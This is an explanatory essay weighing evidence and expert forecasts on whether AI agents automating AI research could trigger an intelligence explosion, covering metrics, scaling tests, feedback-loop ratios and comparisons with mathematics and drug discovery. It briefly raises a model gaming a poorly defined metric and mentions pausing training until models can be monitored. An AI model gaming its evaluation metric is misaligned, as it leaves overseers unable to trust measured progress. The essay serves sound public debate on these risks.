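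In Karpathy's two-day experiment, 700 trials produced about 20 improvements, which together cut training time by 11%. If later trials helped as much as these, doubling the training speed would take around 120 improvements and 4,000 trials, which a company with thousands of agents could easily run. But in the AutoScientists experiments, the average gain per trial shrank about 12-fold once the easy improvements were gone.

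### Who defines the score?

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses an objection from Cindy Wu. She argues that before a model can improve on a metric, somebody has to define the metric so that the model cannot game it, which takes data and practice environments. Wu considers turning fuzzy goals into formal targets to be most of the work of building general AI, and thinks Patel skips this step by assuming that AI will automate the data too.

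Patel replies that lower loss on held-out text is the goal of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not just a proxy for progress. He also suggests broader tests, such as how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, or how quickly a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He points out that good methods tend to generalise. Researchers designed the Transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding, yet both proved useful almost everywhere.

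Loss is a good test of part of the work. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan adds that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Judging a model by loss alone can therefore miss large improvements. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

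Patel's own research also gives Wu some support. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, trained models using different combinations of the public methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given level of ability 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. Together that is a 44-fold gain, with data accounting for about two-thirds of the doublings. But Patel and Han could not use loss, the metric Patel trusts most, to measure the larger gain from data, because that meant comparing models trained on different text. They instead used ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, which gave noisier results.

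Patel answers that the data improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, neither of which required expertise outside machine learning. This is a good reason to think that agents can do the work, but it gives less support to the idea that they can decide what the filtered data should make a model good at, which was Wu's point. The study was also small, at 10¹⁹ operations per training run, and covered only pretraining.

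### From small models to large ones

A laboratory with a sound metric still has to test most ideas on small models. Zhao and colleagues found that such tests can reject bad changes to the Transformer but rank the promising ones poorly. Small tests can also miss good ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help little or do harm in small training runs but become valuable in large ones. One is the mixture of experts, a design that sends each piece of text through only a few of the network's many parts. In Davidson's invented example, it makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A laboratory that screened ideas at the smaller scale would probably miss it.

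This makes the small experiment look rather like a drug screen with mediocre predictive validity. But AI laboratories can repeat a promising test at ten and then a hundred times the size, as happened in the search that found the Lion optimiser. They also learn within months how well the full-sized model works, so they can keep correcting their small tests against those results. Drug companies wait a decade for the same information and get it for very few candidates.

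### Is the loop strong enough?

The sceptics' numerical case concerns the self-improvement loop, in which better AI speeds up research and so produces still better AI. Many models of the loop, Davidson explains, depend on one ratio:

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Algorithmic efficiency is how much a laboratory can achieve with a given amount of computing. The ratio is above 1 if doubling the research effort more than doubles this efficiency. The same chips can then run more than twice as many AI researchers, so progress accelerates without more hardware. If the ratio is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, and the acceleration fades.

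Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Smith summarizes the reasoning in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026): OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, each gain in ability produces a smaller speed-up than the last, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing and money, and progress shows no sign of accelerating.

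If each improvement leads to another one a fifth as large, an initial gain of 1 grows to 1.25 in total. If each is a tenth as large, the total is 1.11. If each is 90% as large, the total is 10, so the total rises steeply as the loop gets close to sustaining itself.

Later evidence counts against Naam's claim about acceleration. Soon after he wrote in September, METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and OpenAI released the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

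Faster progress is still consistent with the rest of the argument, because the companies were also spending more. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose analysis Smith describes, find that progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

The estimate could also go out of date as agents take on more of the work. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. By Amdahl's law, doing 26% of a project instantly would make the whole project only 1.35 times faster, while doing 90% instantly would make it 10 times faster. A feedback loop measured when people still led most of the work may therefore look much weaker than the one that follows. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an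 Intelligence Explosion?* makes the optimistic version of this case, in which full automation adds the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand now working on leading models. Naam has since argued that large groups of agents are less effective than many people believe.

Davidson identifies a bias that favours the sceptics. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the newer model. The new methods seem to be 3.3 times as efficient. But some of them work well only because the company had more computing power by then, which it would not have if the supply of chips were fixed. If the company tried the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, they might be only 2.5 times as efficient.

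In these invented figures, the growth rate of efficiency falls by about a quarter. A drop of that size would lower a ratio of 1.2 to 0.9, so that progress would slow down instead of accelerating, but it would hardly matter if the ratio were far from 1. Davidson expects the real bias to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before their computing power has grown much.

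The time each round takes also limits the loop. If every round doubled an AI system's abilities and took three months, they would grow 16-fold in a year. If the first round took three months and each later round took half as long as the previous one, infinitely many rounds would fit into six months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time per round rapidly approaches zero, which is hard to achieve while a round includes training a large model. Growth could still be dramatic, since the paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

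### Erdil and Kokotajlo

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagree mainly about this loop. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

Erdil doubts that AI could keep improving itself over many powers of ten with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed stock of real-world data, because he thinks the evidence is too thin to make that likely. His median date for full automation is 2040. Together, his forecasts imply about ten percentage points of probability per year until 2029 and less than three per year for the following decade, so he thinks the wait may be long if the explosion does not come soon. These figures are approximate because the forecasts describe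 slightly different events.

Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, unless something slows them down, and that a large acceleration would probably follow. He expects models' current weaknesses, such as needing a lot of data to learn something, to disappear quickly once that happens. Each step has to be quite likely for the chance of both to exceed 50%. For example, a 75% chance of automation by the end of 2028 and a 70% chance of a large acceleration afterwards give a 53% chance of both.

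Other observers hold views between these positions or to either side of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, suspects that the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies their employees' fears, and recalls that the main risks people warned about in 2023 and 2024 did not appear when predicted.

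### Five features

| | Mathematics | Drug discovery | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the cheap test | Exact for formal proofs | Often poor | Excellent for the speed of code, mixed for training methods |
| Final test | Usually hours or days | About ten years of trials | A full-sized training run, costly but over within months |
| Rare wins | One theorem can settle many others | A few drugs earn much of the return | The Transformer, among many gains of a few per cent |
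| Does the tool also improve judgment? | Yes for finding proofs, unclear for choosing questions | Not in the case of screening robots | Possibly |
| Outside limits | Few, apart from readers' time | Regulators, patients and trial sites | Chips, security and possibly agreed limits |

AI research is closer to mathematics than to drug discovery in how soon researchers learn whether an idea worked. But the accuracy of its quick tests varies by task, so the comparison with mathematics fits optimising code much better than it fits choosing a new training method.

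The success of the Transformer suggests that a few ideas in AI research are worth far more than the rest, which would favour testing as many ideas as possible. The modest gains from new optimisers suggest that such valuable ideas are rare. Estimating how the value of ideas is distributed, as Azevedo and colleagues did for Bing, would require the AI laboratories' private records.

AI research and drug discovery differ most in their outside limits. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, expects regulation and clinical trials to hold medicine back more than ever, however much companies spend on speeding up the work before trials. AI companies can try a new training method internally without waiting for patients or a drug regulator. They could still limit themselves voluntarily. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies commit not to go below an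 agreed level of loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. Lorica notes that Anthropic worries companies would shift their effort to reinforcement learning or use the waiting time to find better training methods.

### Could the machines learn to choose?

Testing more compounds never enabled screening robots to choose which protein to target, and people kept making that choice. AI laboratories use the same models to write code, interpret results and suggest what to try next, so a better model may improve both execution and judgment. This difference is the biggest reason to doubt that AI research will repeat the history of drug research.

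Theorem provers are an encouraging precedent, since they improved far more from learning which steps to try than they had from faster computers. AI laboratories may be able to train similar judgment. They have records of thousands of experiments, each with a proposed change and a measured result, and a model could practise predicting which changes would help. Anthropic's 26% figure suggests that Claude already makes some of these choices, although GovAI describes this work as done with "only high-level supervision", so people still set its overall direction.

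In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) argues the other side. Lambert expects models to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run experiments on many chips, but thinks researchers who see this happening wrongly conclude that AI will soon surpass them at the whole job. Lambert expects easier engineering to make good ideas more valuable relative to good execution, but not to make the models dramatically different in nature.

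Models could learn to predict the outcome of next week's experiment from thousands of past examples. Learning to judge which ideas are important would be harder, because there are few examples as important as the Transformer, and their value took years to become clear. Even mathematics has this difficulty. One theme of Grant Sanderson's interview with Patel is that it can take a century to confirm that a conceptual breakthrough was worth having.

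So far, the evidence that models have good judgment comes mostly from small choices, and METR's findings suggest that they still struggle with larger ones. Laboratories could measure judgment more directly by giving agents and experienced researchers the same number of chips, letting each group choose its own experiments, and having the same agents write all the code. Any difference in the results would then come mainly from which experiments each group chose.
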